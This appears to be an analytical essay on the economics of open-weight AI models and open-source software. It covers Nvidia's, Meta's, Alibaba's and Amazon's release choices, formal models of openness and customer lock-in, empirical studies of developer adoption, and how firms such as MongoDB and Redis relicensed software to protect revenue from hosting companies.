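IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Much of this was investment in IBM's own business. Ante (2001), in *It's pouring cash into an all-out effort to promote Linux*, lists 2,000 programmers writing Linux versions of IBM's software, at least $100 million for consulting, training and support services, and 7,000 salespeople pitching Linux to customers. A third of IBM's television advertising that quarter was about Linux. Analysts quoted by Vaughan-Nichols, in *IBM and Linux*, said the $1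 billion covered a division that also worked on AIX, IBM's proprietary version of Unix, and IBM declined to give a breakdown. Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *The Economics of Technology Sharing*, cite the $1 billion as reported spending on open-source projects, which probably overstates what IBM gave away.

IBM was contributing $100 million a year to Linux and other open projects by the mid-2000s, according to Communications of the ACM's *IBM’s Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source*. That was about a tenth of what companies together spent on Linux. IBM also gave the Eclipse consortium programming tools that it valued at $40 million, and later merged the consortium's improvements into a product it sold.

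IBM made its money on the hardware, software and consulting that customers bought with Linux. When a Toronto drug-research company bought a Linux supercomputer, half of the multimillion-dollar price went on consulting and software. According to Datamation, IBM said that Linux had brought in $1.5 billion of revenue in 2002 and that the business was profitable. Some of those customers would presumably have bought other IBM machines without Linux, so it added less than $1.5 billion to IBM's revenue.

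Rivals benefited as well. Ante reports that IBM's share of small Linux server sales fell from 18 to 15 per cent during 2001, while Compaq's rose to 29 per cent and Dell's to 19 per cent. IBM's server sales alone look too small to justify paying for Linux, but nearly 60 per cent of its revenue came from software and services, where it was much stronger. It also had to pay for only part of Linux, since others had already written the system and shared the cost of improving it. In the earlier example, a chip maker that had to contribute only 4,000 towards the free model would break even with a tenth of the market.

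IBM kept most of its software closed, including its DB2 database, and made about a quarter of its revenue and a much higher share of its profit from proprietary software. Fraser Davidson, a vice-president of IBM's software business, told Buckley in *Leading, but carefully* that "you don't launch stuff that competes with your own core business". Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux* reports that IBM later promised a second $1 billion to adapt Linux to its own Power servers.

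### Nvidia pays for models to sell chips

Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips, so by the reasoning in the example, it should be the firm that pays for free models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to a filing with the US financial regulator that executives confirmed to WIRED. If Nvidia kept 65 cents of each extra dollar of sales after production costs, it would need $8 billion a year in extra sales to recover the $5.2 billion a year it spent.

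In August 2026 Nvidia also reportedly bought help from Poolside, a start-up that trains models, investing $1 billion in it and agreeing to pay $6 billion to license its training technology. QbitAI (量子位), in *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026), adds that the licence is not exclusive, so Poolside can still sell the technology to others. A firm trying to win the market for models would probably have insisted on an exclusive licence.

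Nvidia released the weights of its Nemotron 3 models, along with training data, training recipes and the software for training on large groups of chips. Most developers keep these from rivals, but anyone who uses Nvidia's recipes needs chips, and is therefore more likely to become Nvidia's customer than its rival.

Nvidia earns its money from processors, networking equipment, complete systems and business software. It does not give away its chip designs or CUDA, the proprietary software layer that programs use to run on its processors. When it launched its open Nemotron 3 models, it quoted the investor Navin Chaddha of Mayfield, who said they would help founders "tap into NVIDIA's massive installed base". A year later, in December 2026, it presented its newest open models as a way to advance American technology leadership. Both statements are promotional, but Chaddha's is closer to the commercial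 reason for releasing the models.

Free models may also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Bao (鲍), in *英伟达开源战略升级*, cites a quarterly filing in which three direct customers accounted for 21, 17 and 16 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. These customers may be distributors or server makers buying for many users, so three firms do not necessarily use over half the chips. Still, some of the largest users are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, which a bank or a factory running an open model is much less likely to do. Amazon says it has nearly a million of its own Trainium 2 chips serving Anthropic's Claude, and Google trains and runs models on its own processors.

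This second motive helps answer an objection to the first. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026), an investor's newsletter, argues that each dollar of profit a closed developer makes on its models is a dollar not spent on chips. But closed developers are also very large buyers of computing, so part of what customers pay them reaches chip makers anyway. Nvidia could gain from open models even if total spending on chips stayed the same, because more of its sales would go to buyers with less bargaining power.

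Cheaper models may not always increase demand for chips. DeepSeek released the weights of an impressive model in December 2024, and 33 days later investors briefly cut more than half a trillion dollars from Nvidia's market value, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by the analyst firm RedMonk. Many feared at the time that efficient models would need fewer chips. A model that halves the computing needed for each task raises total demand only if people then run more than twice as many tasks. Nvidia appears to expect that they will, since its own smallest Nemotron 3 model saves a great deal of computing by using at most 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

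By December 2026 Nvidia had another reason to encourage demand. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) links the launch of Nemotron 4 Super to falling processor rental prices in Asia and to Nvidia's wish for customers to run models on their own machines.

### Two cloud companies

Cloud companies also gain when models are free, but customers can download a model from one of them and run it on another's machines.

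Alibaba's Qwen models help it sell computing. RedMonk says that Alibaba and Google have developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft have, partly to bring business to their clouds. Alibaba's licences for Qwen 3.8-Max seem designed to protect that business. Alibaba released a version with 27 billion parameters under a standard open-source licence, but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion. The small version can attract developers because it runs on ordinary hardware. Since the large one needs the kind of computing Alibaba rents out, limits on its commercial use could stop rival clouds from selling it freely. Qwen 3.6 Plus remains entirely closed.

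Alibaba may have reasons to release free models besides selling cloud computing. China's government treats open-weight models as a route to leadership in AI, and RedMonk lists Alibaba among the companies the government helps subsidise, through vehicles such as an $8 billion national investment fund. A subsidy reduces what a firm spends on a free model, so a smaller gain in cloud sales is enough to justify releasing it.

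Amazon changed position within a year. At its conference in late 2025, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." This made sense because Amazon could rent out computers to run models that others had paid to train. In the chip example, a firm with 30 per cent of the market gains 12,000 if somebody else pays for the free model, but loses 8,000 if it pays for the model itself.

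In December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo. Amazon earns its money from the cloud, where it rents out computing and sells access to closed models such as Claude, and it keeps its cloud software and Trainium chip designs to itself. Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model at release, so it is a weak competitor for Claude's most demanding customers and takes little from Amazon's income as a reseller.

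The supply of free models from others had also become less secure. Most of the best ones were Chinese, and in July 2026 the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using them. A cloud company that had relied on those models would have had more reason to fund its own, though this is an inference from the timing. It is too early for usage figures to show whether Ergo brings Amazon any business.

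### Who signed the letter of July 2026

The threat of a ban also prompted the largest public statement in favour of open weights. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted a joint letter within days, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists many signatories. Most of them sell something that goes with a model or buy models to build into their own products.

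| What they mainly sell | Signatories include | Why free models help or hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Lenovo | More organisations buy machines to run models |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | More customers rent machines |
| Hosting for open models | Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten | Open models are what they host |
| Business software | SAP, ServiceNow, Workday, Notion | Adding AI to their products costs less |
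| Open-weight models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | New limits could block their releases |
| Closed models | OpenAI | Free models take customers |

Google belongs in several rows. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz signed too, as did IBM and Meta. Anthropic's name does not appear.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and protect customers from being locked into a single provider. They also ask the government to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared training data and testing tools. Many of them would profit from wider access because they could supply the computing. Their argument about lock-in may still be right, but it comes mostly from firms that benefit when customers spend less on closed models.

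OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, and both signed a day after the letter first appeared. The letter gives the same reasons for all signatories, so it does not explain why either company joined. Since both sell closed models, they may not have wanted to appear to favour a ban on cheaper competitors. Signing was a small commitment, since nothing in the text requires a signatory to release a model.

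Anthropic says it is concerned that open-weight models lack guardrails and would let attackers do serious harm. RedMonk accepts that Anthropic sincerely believes this but also sees a commercial incentive. (RedMonk lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as clients, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.) Either motive would explain the missing signature. Whether Anthropic releases the weights of older models would be a better test, because a company worried only about dangerous capabilities could release a model too weak to add to the danger.

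The signatories' releases are more informative than their signatures. Nvidia has published models along with much of the training recipe. IBM publishes its Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and sells consulting and software to the businesses that use them. Google publishes Gemma, a family of small models trained on Gemini's outputs, but charges for Gemini itself. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 but still sells its strongest models only as a service. Meta has changed its release policy more than once. Microsoft hosts the letter but has been less active than Google in developing models of any kind.

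Google and OpenAI thus support open weights in general while charging for their own best models. They lose little revenue by releasing smaller ones, since a customer who needs Gemini's abilities will not get them from Gemma. So the complement strategy does not lead every signatory to release free models as good as the best closed ones. Nvidia has a stronger reason to try, because it does not depend on selling access to a model. Bao argues that Nvidia needs to try, since a bank or government department will not buy many chips to run a model far behind the best closed ones.

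### When the complement stops paying

Companies that give software away usually choose the layer they do not sell. Apple did this when it released the core of its Mac operating system as an open project called Darwin. West estimates that Apple withheld about 75 per cent of the system, including the graphical interface that people bought Macs for. Darwin did much the same as existing free systems, which made it less useful to outside programmers. By December 2002, an organisation set up to develop Darwin independently had 48 identifiable contributors.

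A company can also hurt its own sales by opening the wrong layer. Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, paid for free software such as StarOffice to make its machines more attractive. It also promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any make of computer. Spolsky pointed out that Java made Sun's hardware easier to replace. Encouraging both cheap software and interchangeable hardware weakened Sun's ability to charge a high price for either.

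Open-weight models could also weaken Nvidia's position. DeepSeek has begun running its models on Huawei chips, and any developer can adapt published weights to another maker's processors. If switching chips becomes easy, chip makers will compete more on price, and users will get more of the benefit of free models. Nvidia therefore has reason to fund free models while keeping CUDA closed, since CUDA makes it harder to move a working system to other chips. A customer who uses open weights to avoid depending on a model developer may still depend on a chip maker or a cloud company.

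Support for the free product can also end when the paid one fails. Netscape gave away its web browser from 1994 to help sell software for web servers. The media company AOL Time Warner later bought Netscape and dropped the server software, which was selling poorly. Spolsky argues that it kept paying for the browser because it sold entertainment, which cheap browsers helped people reach. He admits that Netscape's managers may not have planned this so carefully. But an owner with nothing else to sell would have had no commercial reason to keep supporting the browser.

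The same could happen to open models if the profit on chips or cloud computing fell sharply. A modest fall in demand might make Nvidia spend more on free models to attract customers, but a long one would leave it with less money to spend and less to gain from each new customer. Developers without a large complementary business are more exposed. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later. Users would keep the weights already published but would need another developer to train the next model.

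## When a developer gains by opening its model

Chip makers and cloud companies can profit from a free model because they sell something else. A developer that earns its money by selling access to its own model takes a bigger risk, because rivals can use whatever it publishes. It may still gain if openness attracts customers who stay, or if outsiders' work on the model helps it build a better one.

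### Three firms and two periods

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues work out how openness affects whether customers stay. Their theory has three firms. An established developer sells access to its model, and a deployer, such as the contract company, builds a product on it. In the second period, a newcomer offers an equally capable model for a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

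Before the newcomer arrives, the established developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee for each unit of use, and how open to be, from zero up to a fixed maximum. Openness means anything that makes the model cheaper to adapt, including downloadable weights, good documentation, shared tools and a permissive licence, so a closed model with good documentation counts as partly open.

The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more. Xu and colleagues choose units so that effort, quality and use are all the same number, Q. The deployer earns θ from each unit of use and pays the fee out of it. Each improvement is harder than the last, so the cost of adaptation rises with the square of the effort.

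| What the deployer does | What the adaptation costs |
|---|---|
| Adapts the established model in period 1 | cQ₁² / (1 + η₁) |
| Stays with that model in period 2 | cQ₂² / ((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)) |
| Moves to the newcomer's model in period 2 | cQ₂² / ((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂′)) |

The parameter c sets the general level of costs, and η (eta) stands for openness. The established developer's openness in the first period is η₁, and the two developers' openness in the second period is η₂ and η₂′. The parameter k is how much the deployer learns about the established model from each unit of first-period use. That experience lowers the cost of staying with the established model but not the cost of using the newcomer's.

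First-period openness lowers a deployer's cost of moving to a rival's model because the deployer can reuse published designs and tools. For example, DeepSeek built one of its R1 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Both models have the same architecture, and the same free software can fine-tune them. A deployer that had set up its training and testing for Qwen could keep much of that work when it tried DeepSeek's model.

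In the second period neither developer has later business to protect, so both open their models fully. The established developer must also match the newcomer's low fee, because in the range that Xu and colleagues study, it would lose the deployer if it charged the high fee. The deployer then stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁, meaning that its experience with the old model saves it at least as much as the established developer's openness saves it on the new model.

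More openness in the first period encourages use, which adds to the deployer's experience, but it also helps the newcomer. The help to the newcomer grows faster than the deployer's experience, so a developer that opens too far loses its customer. A low fee also encourages use, without helping the newcomer.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The established developer has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest" it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave. Under "Defend" it also charges the high fee but opens only as far as it can without losing the deployer. Under "Dominate" it charges the low fee, which gives it enough experience to be fairly open and still keep the deployer.

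Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a deployer that earns 5 per unit of use (θ), a cost level (c) of 1, a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5, and first-period openness (η₁) of at most 1.5. The deployer's best choice of effort in the first period is (1 + η₁)(θ − fee) / 2c. Under Harvest, openness is 1.5 and the fee is 2.5, so effort is (1 + 1.5)(5 − 2.5) / 2, or 3.125. The developer collects 2.5 per unit, or 7.81 in total, and earns nothing in the second period.

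The other two strategies earn more as k rises. With k at 0.20, Defend allows openness of 0.33. The deployer's use is then 1.67, and 0.20 × 1.67 is 0.33, which is just enough to keep the deployer. The developer earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second, slightly more in total than under Harvest.

| k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
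| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

The developer switches from Harvest to Defend when k reaches 0.192, and from Defend to Dominate when k reaches 0.237. Its openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32 at the first switch, rises gradually to 0.42 as k increases, then jumps to 1.14 when the developer cuts its fee.

A developer therefore profits from secrecy when lock-in is moderate, because its customers are worth keeping but would leave if switching became a little easier. It can be open when customers learn little that is specific to its model, since it expects to lose them anyway, and also when they learn a great deal, since they will stay.

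### Making openness compulsory

Suppose a government required full openness when k was 0.25. The developer could no longer keep the deployer, so it would have no reason to charge a low first-period fee and would raise it from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use would fall from 5.14 to 3.13, even though the model had become easier to adapt. In the second period, the deployer would move to the newcomer, whose model would now be easy to adapt, and use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1.

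Total welfare, meaning the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users, would rise from 145.4 to 154.2. The newcomer would gain 7.0 and users 7.9, while the established developer would lose 1.2. The deployer would lose 5.0, because it would pay more in extra fees in the first period than it would save on adaptation in the second.

The rule lowers welfare only if k is above about 0.257. At 0.26, welfare falls from 158.7 to 154.2, because the developer would have been almost fully open at the low fee anyway. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". It is a prominent finding of the paper, but in this example it occurs at less than 4 per cent of the values of k they consider, which stop at 0.267.

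Under Defend, the same rule does far more good. At k = 0.20, the developer gains about 0.1 in profit by restricting openness, but total welfare is 56 instead of the 154 it would reach with full openness. The exact ratio of loss to gain means little because it depends on how the theory values extra use, but the developer's gain from secrecy can clearly be tiny compared with what everyone else loses.

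Fairly small changes to the assumptions also remove the trap. In this example, compulsory openness never lowers welfare if the deployer's experience helps even slightly with the newcomer's model (a learning effect above about 0.005), or if published material is no more than two-thirds as useful for adapting that model as the theory first assumes.

Xu and colleagues also consider a newcomer that must pay to enter the market. If entry costs between about 2.8 and 7.0, the established developer can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in both periods. If full openness is compulsory, the newcomer enters, and welfare rises even after subtracting the cost of entry. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require only particular documents and disclosures, much less than the full openness in these examples.

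Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In the same example, with a low fee of 0.8 and k at 0.185, the developer charges the low fee when there is no subsidy. Now suppose the government pays the deployer 0.5 per unit of use. This increases first-period use at a given fee by enough to make the high fee more profitable, so the developer charges 2.5 and cuts its openness from 0.64 to 0.38. The deployer then pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, and first-period use falls from 3.4 to 2.1. When k is between about 0.05 and 0.066, the same subsidy leads the developer to open fully, and all three firms and the users gain, before counting the cost to the government.

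If the established developer and the deployer merged, the fee between them would disappear, but in the basic version of the theory the deployer could also no longer use the newcomer's model. With the original numbers, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit once k passes about 0.12, but raises total welfare only once k passes about 0.18. Between those values, the firms would want to merge even though society would be worse off. The harm is smaller if the merged firm can still use the newcomer's model for some of its work.

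### High fees without openness

The best-known closed developers charge high fees and keep their weights secret, which looks most like Defend. But customers on OpenRouter switched models quickly during 2025, which suggests their experience with one model either mattered little or carried over to the next. In the theory, when learning is weak in this way, a developer opens its model fully and charges the high fee.

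The mismatch most likely arises because Xu and colleagues leave out self-hosting and rival hosts. A developer that publishes its weights will struggle to charge a high fee for running them, because Fireworks or Together AI can run the same model for less. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence and still charges customers who want Alibaba to fine-tune the model or run it on dedicated machines. But those customers can move to another host without changing models, which the deployer in the theory cannot do.

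The theory also assumes that the two models are equally capable. A developer with a clearly better model could keep its customers even if they had learned nothing specific to it. For both reasons, the theory applies more to how much documentation and tooling a developer should share than to whether it should publish its weights.

No one yet knows the value of k for real products. Xu and colleagues suggest giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measuring what it costs each team to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks of the same quality. The saving on the familiar model would show how much experience is worth, and the saving on the rival would show how much of that experience carries over when a team switches. Coding agents would be a good place to start. If they are raising k from a low level, the theory predicts that developers will become less open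 before they become more open.

### Paying now for a better model later

Outside work can also improve the developer's next model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate how much this matters. They followed 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI from July 2023 to October 2025, and counted how many developers built on each model every month.

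Each model's openness score, from 0 to 1, is the average of six marks, for its weights, licence, data, technical description, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.83, for example, because its licence had restrictions and Meta described its training data only in general terms.

Weaker models attracted more developers when they were more open. This effect shrank as model quality rose and vanished at a quality score of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17 and the best scored 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because few people have the machines to run the best models themselves, so permission to do so is worth less.

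They then compared successive generations of models and found that a hundred extra developers building on one model was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor. That is a large effect, but it is based on 62 pairs of models and is only weakly statistically significant. A firm with a popular model may also have had more money or talent for the next one.

Jamison and Yu conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost. They attribute the rest to the future value of a better model and a larger community of developers. Only Qwen had a statistically significant immediate return. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

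Jamison and Yu inferred the "cost" in this result without any figures for sales lost to rivals or advantages given away. They assumed a value for each developer who adopted a model, then looked for the costs that would make the firms' actual choices as close as possible to the most profitable ones. They used those costs to estimate how much of the return came immediately and how much came later.

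Suppose a firm opens its model and immediately gains 4, and an economist infers from the firm's behaviour that opening it must have cost 10. If the economist's theory includes only one other benefit, future gains, it will attribute the remaining 6 entirely to them. But the firm may have wanted political goodwill or a better reputation among researchers, or its managers may have made a mistake. The economist cannot use this calculation to distinguish these possibilities from a sound investment.

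The estimates also depend heavily on the starting assumption. Jamison and Yu first set the immediate value of each adopter at 2.5, but their second step put it at about 0.03. When they repeated the procedure with the new value, the results did not converge. Starting from 1 gave a cost parameter below 0.002, and starting from 5 gave one of 211. The future share stayed larger than the immediate share each time, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of how much larger it is.

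Every model in the sample had downloadable weights and got full marks for them, so the differences in openness came from licences, documentation and ease of use. The study can help explain why one open-weight developer shares more than another, but it provides little evidence about why a firm withholds its weights.

### What developers can learn from downloads

Publishing a model's weights may increase its total use while reducing the share of that use the developer can learn from. What the developer learns may therefore not make up for what it gives up by opening the model. If the contract company runs Kimi on its own machines, Moonshot does not see the contracts, the answers or the lawyers' corrections. A developer that runs the model itself can see much more, as far as its customer agreements allow.

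That information is valuable enough for developers to pay for it. Meta has offered customers a cheaper version of its service in exchange for their data, which it would have no reason to do if it could learn as much from downloads.

Developers learn from what outsiders publish, such as tuned versions, training data, methods and reports of faults. By August 2026 Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba can study all of these, but so can competitors such as Moonshot and OpenAI. The original developer has an advantage because outsiders' work on its model is usually easiest to apply to its own next model.

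The release of Meta's first Llama model in February 2023 provides some evidence that opening a model stimulates this kind of work. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of about 4,800 programmers on non-AI projects. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

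Llama may not have caused all of that increase. Language-model research was already growing quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama came out. Habibi still found a smaller increase when the comparison stopped before GPT-4's release. Work on public code clearly increased only among academics. Industry researchers also became more active, but they did not clearly share more.

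### A better model is less likely to be free

Habibi treats the decision to open a model as a choice between faster progress and immediate income. A small firm with few products needs the income. A firm that owned nearly every possible use of language models would gain little from outsiders, since it could do most of the work itself. Firms in between gain the most from openness, because they can put outsiders' improvements into many of their own products.

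Large technology companies seem to be in that middle position. Habibi counted the technical categories covered by patent applications for software that generates language. IBM had filed the most applications, but they covered only about a quarter of the categories, and Microsoft's covered 12 per cent. Even the largest companies evidently leave most uses of the technology to others.

Habibi then tested whether developers are less willing to open a model that is well ahead of the free alternatives. The test used 86 models with reported or estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Habibi calculated each model's lead by subtracting the score of the best open model available at the time from the model's own score. A lead of 10 points out of 100 was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the model.

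Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than non-profits and universities to open a model of similar quality. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely than other companies to do so, which fits the idea that firms with many products gain more from improvements made by outsiders.

The result is a correlation in a small and uneven sample. Many models had no MMLU score, and developers probably publish good scores more readily than bad ones. A few firms, mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, produced most of the best closed models, and the figures would look much the same if those firms would have kept their models closed whatever their lead. The paper dates from January 2025, so it does not cover the releases that have most changed the market since then.

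Moonshot is a clear exception. It has no large family of products to improve, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every other open-weight model, yet Moonshot soon published the model's weights. Habibi's measure may be based on the wrong competitor here. Customers could also compare Kimi with stronger closed models, so its lead over other open-weight models did not let Moonshot charge what Anthropic charges.

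### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta's releases are a useful test of these theories because the company changed course twice while remaining the same kind of company. It offered the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not expect much revenue from Llama in the near term. In 2024 he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, as Jamison and Yu note.

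Meta's release of its Llama models fits both the complement strategy and Habibi's theory. Meta had several enormous products that could benefit from a better model, and it gave up little income by publishing one. GPT-4 was well ahead of the early Llama models, so Meta would have found it hard to charge much for them.

On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and offered it only through its own apps and a paid service. Meta had spent heavily on a new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and wanted its models to compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Lost sales had hardly been a concern with Llama, but once Meta began to sell access, publishing the weights would have reduced its sales. Meta was not ahead of its main competitors, so the hope of catching up may be enough to make a firm close its model.

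Meta's short closed period ended on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta had made them by distillation, training them on the outputs of Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models.

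Releasing Glimmer, like Google's release of Gemma, probably cost few sales. Opening Muse Spark itself was a bigger step. Meta published an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, and several other companies began hosting it the same day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Those companies now compete with Meta's own paid service.

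Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This is commercially plausible, since Meta could not expect to charge the leaders' prices for a weaker model but could become the main American alternative to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Meta held the top position among American open-weight models for less than seven weeks, until Amazon released the higher-scoring Ergo.

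### OpenAI and Alibaba

OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, when people used such models mainly for research. Its 2020 model, GPT-3, was far better than any open model, and OpenAI sold access to it instead of publishing it. Habibi sees this as a developer closing its model once it was far enough ahead to sell access.

OpenAI kept its best models closed from then on, but on 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss under a permissive licence. Customers could already download capable models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so withholding a model of similar strength would have done little to make them pay OpenAI. Publishing one gave it a chance to win developers who would otherwise have used a competitor's model. OpenAI therefore belongs with both the leaders that close their models and the firms that open theirs, depending on the model.

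Alibaba, by contrast, published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, it is also ahead of the free alternatives, and Habibi's result suggests that a developer in that position would stop releasing its weights.

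Alibaba may also have kept its new flagship closed to protect its cloud business. This makes the decision harder to interpret, because either explanation would account for it. Either way, the immediate return that Jamison and Yu found for Qwen's earlier models was evidently not enough to persuade Alibaba to open the new one.

| Model | Weights | The developer's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
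| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Models were mainly for research |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Withheld | Far ahead of open models |
| Llama (2023) | Shared with researchers | Well behind GPT-4 within weeks |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Published | Had stronger closed models to sell |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Withheld | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Published | Still trying to catch up |
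| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Published | Ahead of open models, behind the best closed ones |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Withheld | Level with the leaders, by Alibaba's account |

Leading developers mostly keep their best models closed, while followers mostly release theirs openly. The main exception is Muse Spark, which Meta released as a closed model in April 2026 and followed with an open version six months later. The pattern depends on the model as much as on the firm, because developers tend to openly release models they could not sell at a high price.

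Eight releases are too few to prove a rule, especially when they are among the best-known cases. The pattern also leaves out training costs. A leader usually has the most to recover, so it might keep its model closed even if its lead were small.

### Safety and politics

Developers rarely give competition as their reason for opening or closing a model. Those that close often cite the danger of misuse. Habibi observes that some large technology firms began to warn about open models as they began to charge for their own models. The theory also implies that a firm with a large lead gains if open development slows, so it could profit from limits on open releases. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check such warnings carefully, though a warning that benefits the firm can still be correct.

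Meta cites safety in support of opening, saying that open weights help safety research across the field, that Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. The thresholds are a condition for release, so meeting them is not in itself a reason to open the model.

Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and published a version of it in October, a change that danger alone does not easily explain. Meta may have released it because of the extra safety training, or because the model had lost much of its commercial value as free competitors improved. Meta could help settle the matter by saying whether the April model had failed the company's thresholds for open release.

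The political argument is more closely tied to Meta's business. According to Nolan, Zuckerberg argues in his essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He opposes restricting foreign open models and wants the government to remove obstacles for American ones, including disadvantages in training data compared with Chinese developers. Easier access to data would reduce Meta's costs whether its next model was open or closed. Publishing a strong American model also makes his case more persuasive in Washington, a benefit that downloads and sales would not measure.

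Zuckerberg may well believe what he writes, and he argued for open models when Llama was Meta's main effort. But a general belief in openness does not explain Meta's closed model in April or the licence for Muse Spark Open. Meta says it wants everyone to have access to the best models, yet the licence's limited commercial terms let "many developers", not all, use the model for free.

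## How firms restrict what they first gave away

Muse Spark Open's licence denies free use mainly to companies that would sell access to the model themselves. Software developers have long had the same problem with hosting companies that sell access to their programs, and several responded by tightening the terms of programs they had once given away.

### When a host undercuts the developer

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year developing a free database program and makes its money by running the program for 10,000 customers. Servers and support cost $600 a year per customer, and development adds $1,000, so the company must charge $1,600 to break even. A cloud company can download the same program, charge $1,200 and make $600 on every customer, because it pays nothing for development. If half the customers move, the developer must spread the $10 million over the remaining 5,000, and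 its break-even price rises to $2,600.

Developers in this position sometimes relicense open software, which means releasing later versions under more restrictive terms. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies had relicensed since 2018, and attributes the decisions to investors who wanted more profit while large cloud companies sold the same software. RedMonk's *OSS* adds that many of these companies first chose permissive licences to spread their software as widely as possible. They tightened the terms once income mattered more to them than growth.

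A company cannot take back copies it has already licensed. Anyone who holds the last open version can keep using it, change it and pass it on. Forrester's *Restricted source licensing is here* notes that new terms typically apply only to newer releases. The company can withhold its future work, including security fixes. It also keeps its trademark, so a fork (an independent continuation of the last open version) needs a new name.

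A company can tighten its control over software without changing the licence. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, gives the example of Perforce, which kept the licence of its Puppet software but made development and releases private. After Broadcom bought VMware, it began charging for Bitnami's ready-to-run software packages, which had been free.

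### Four licence changes

| Software | Licence changed | New terms | Lasting fork | Open licence added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | SSPL | None | No |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch | August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | BSL | OpenTofu | No |
| Redis | March 2024 | SSPL or Redis's own licence | Valkey | May 2025 |

MongoDB's database already had a fairly demanding open-source licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. The company replaced it with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who hosts the database as a service to publish the source code of every program they use to run the service, including monitoring, backup and storage software. As Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source Trends in Licensing* (2024) explains,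 the SSPL does not forbid hosting, but the burden is heavy enough that most hosts would rather buy a commercial licence. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL but eventually gave up.

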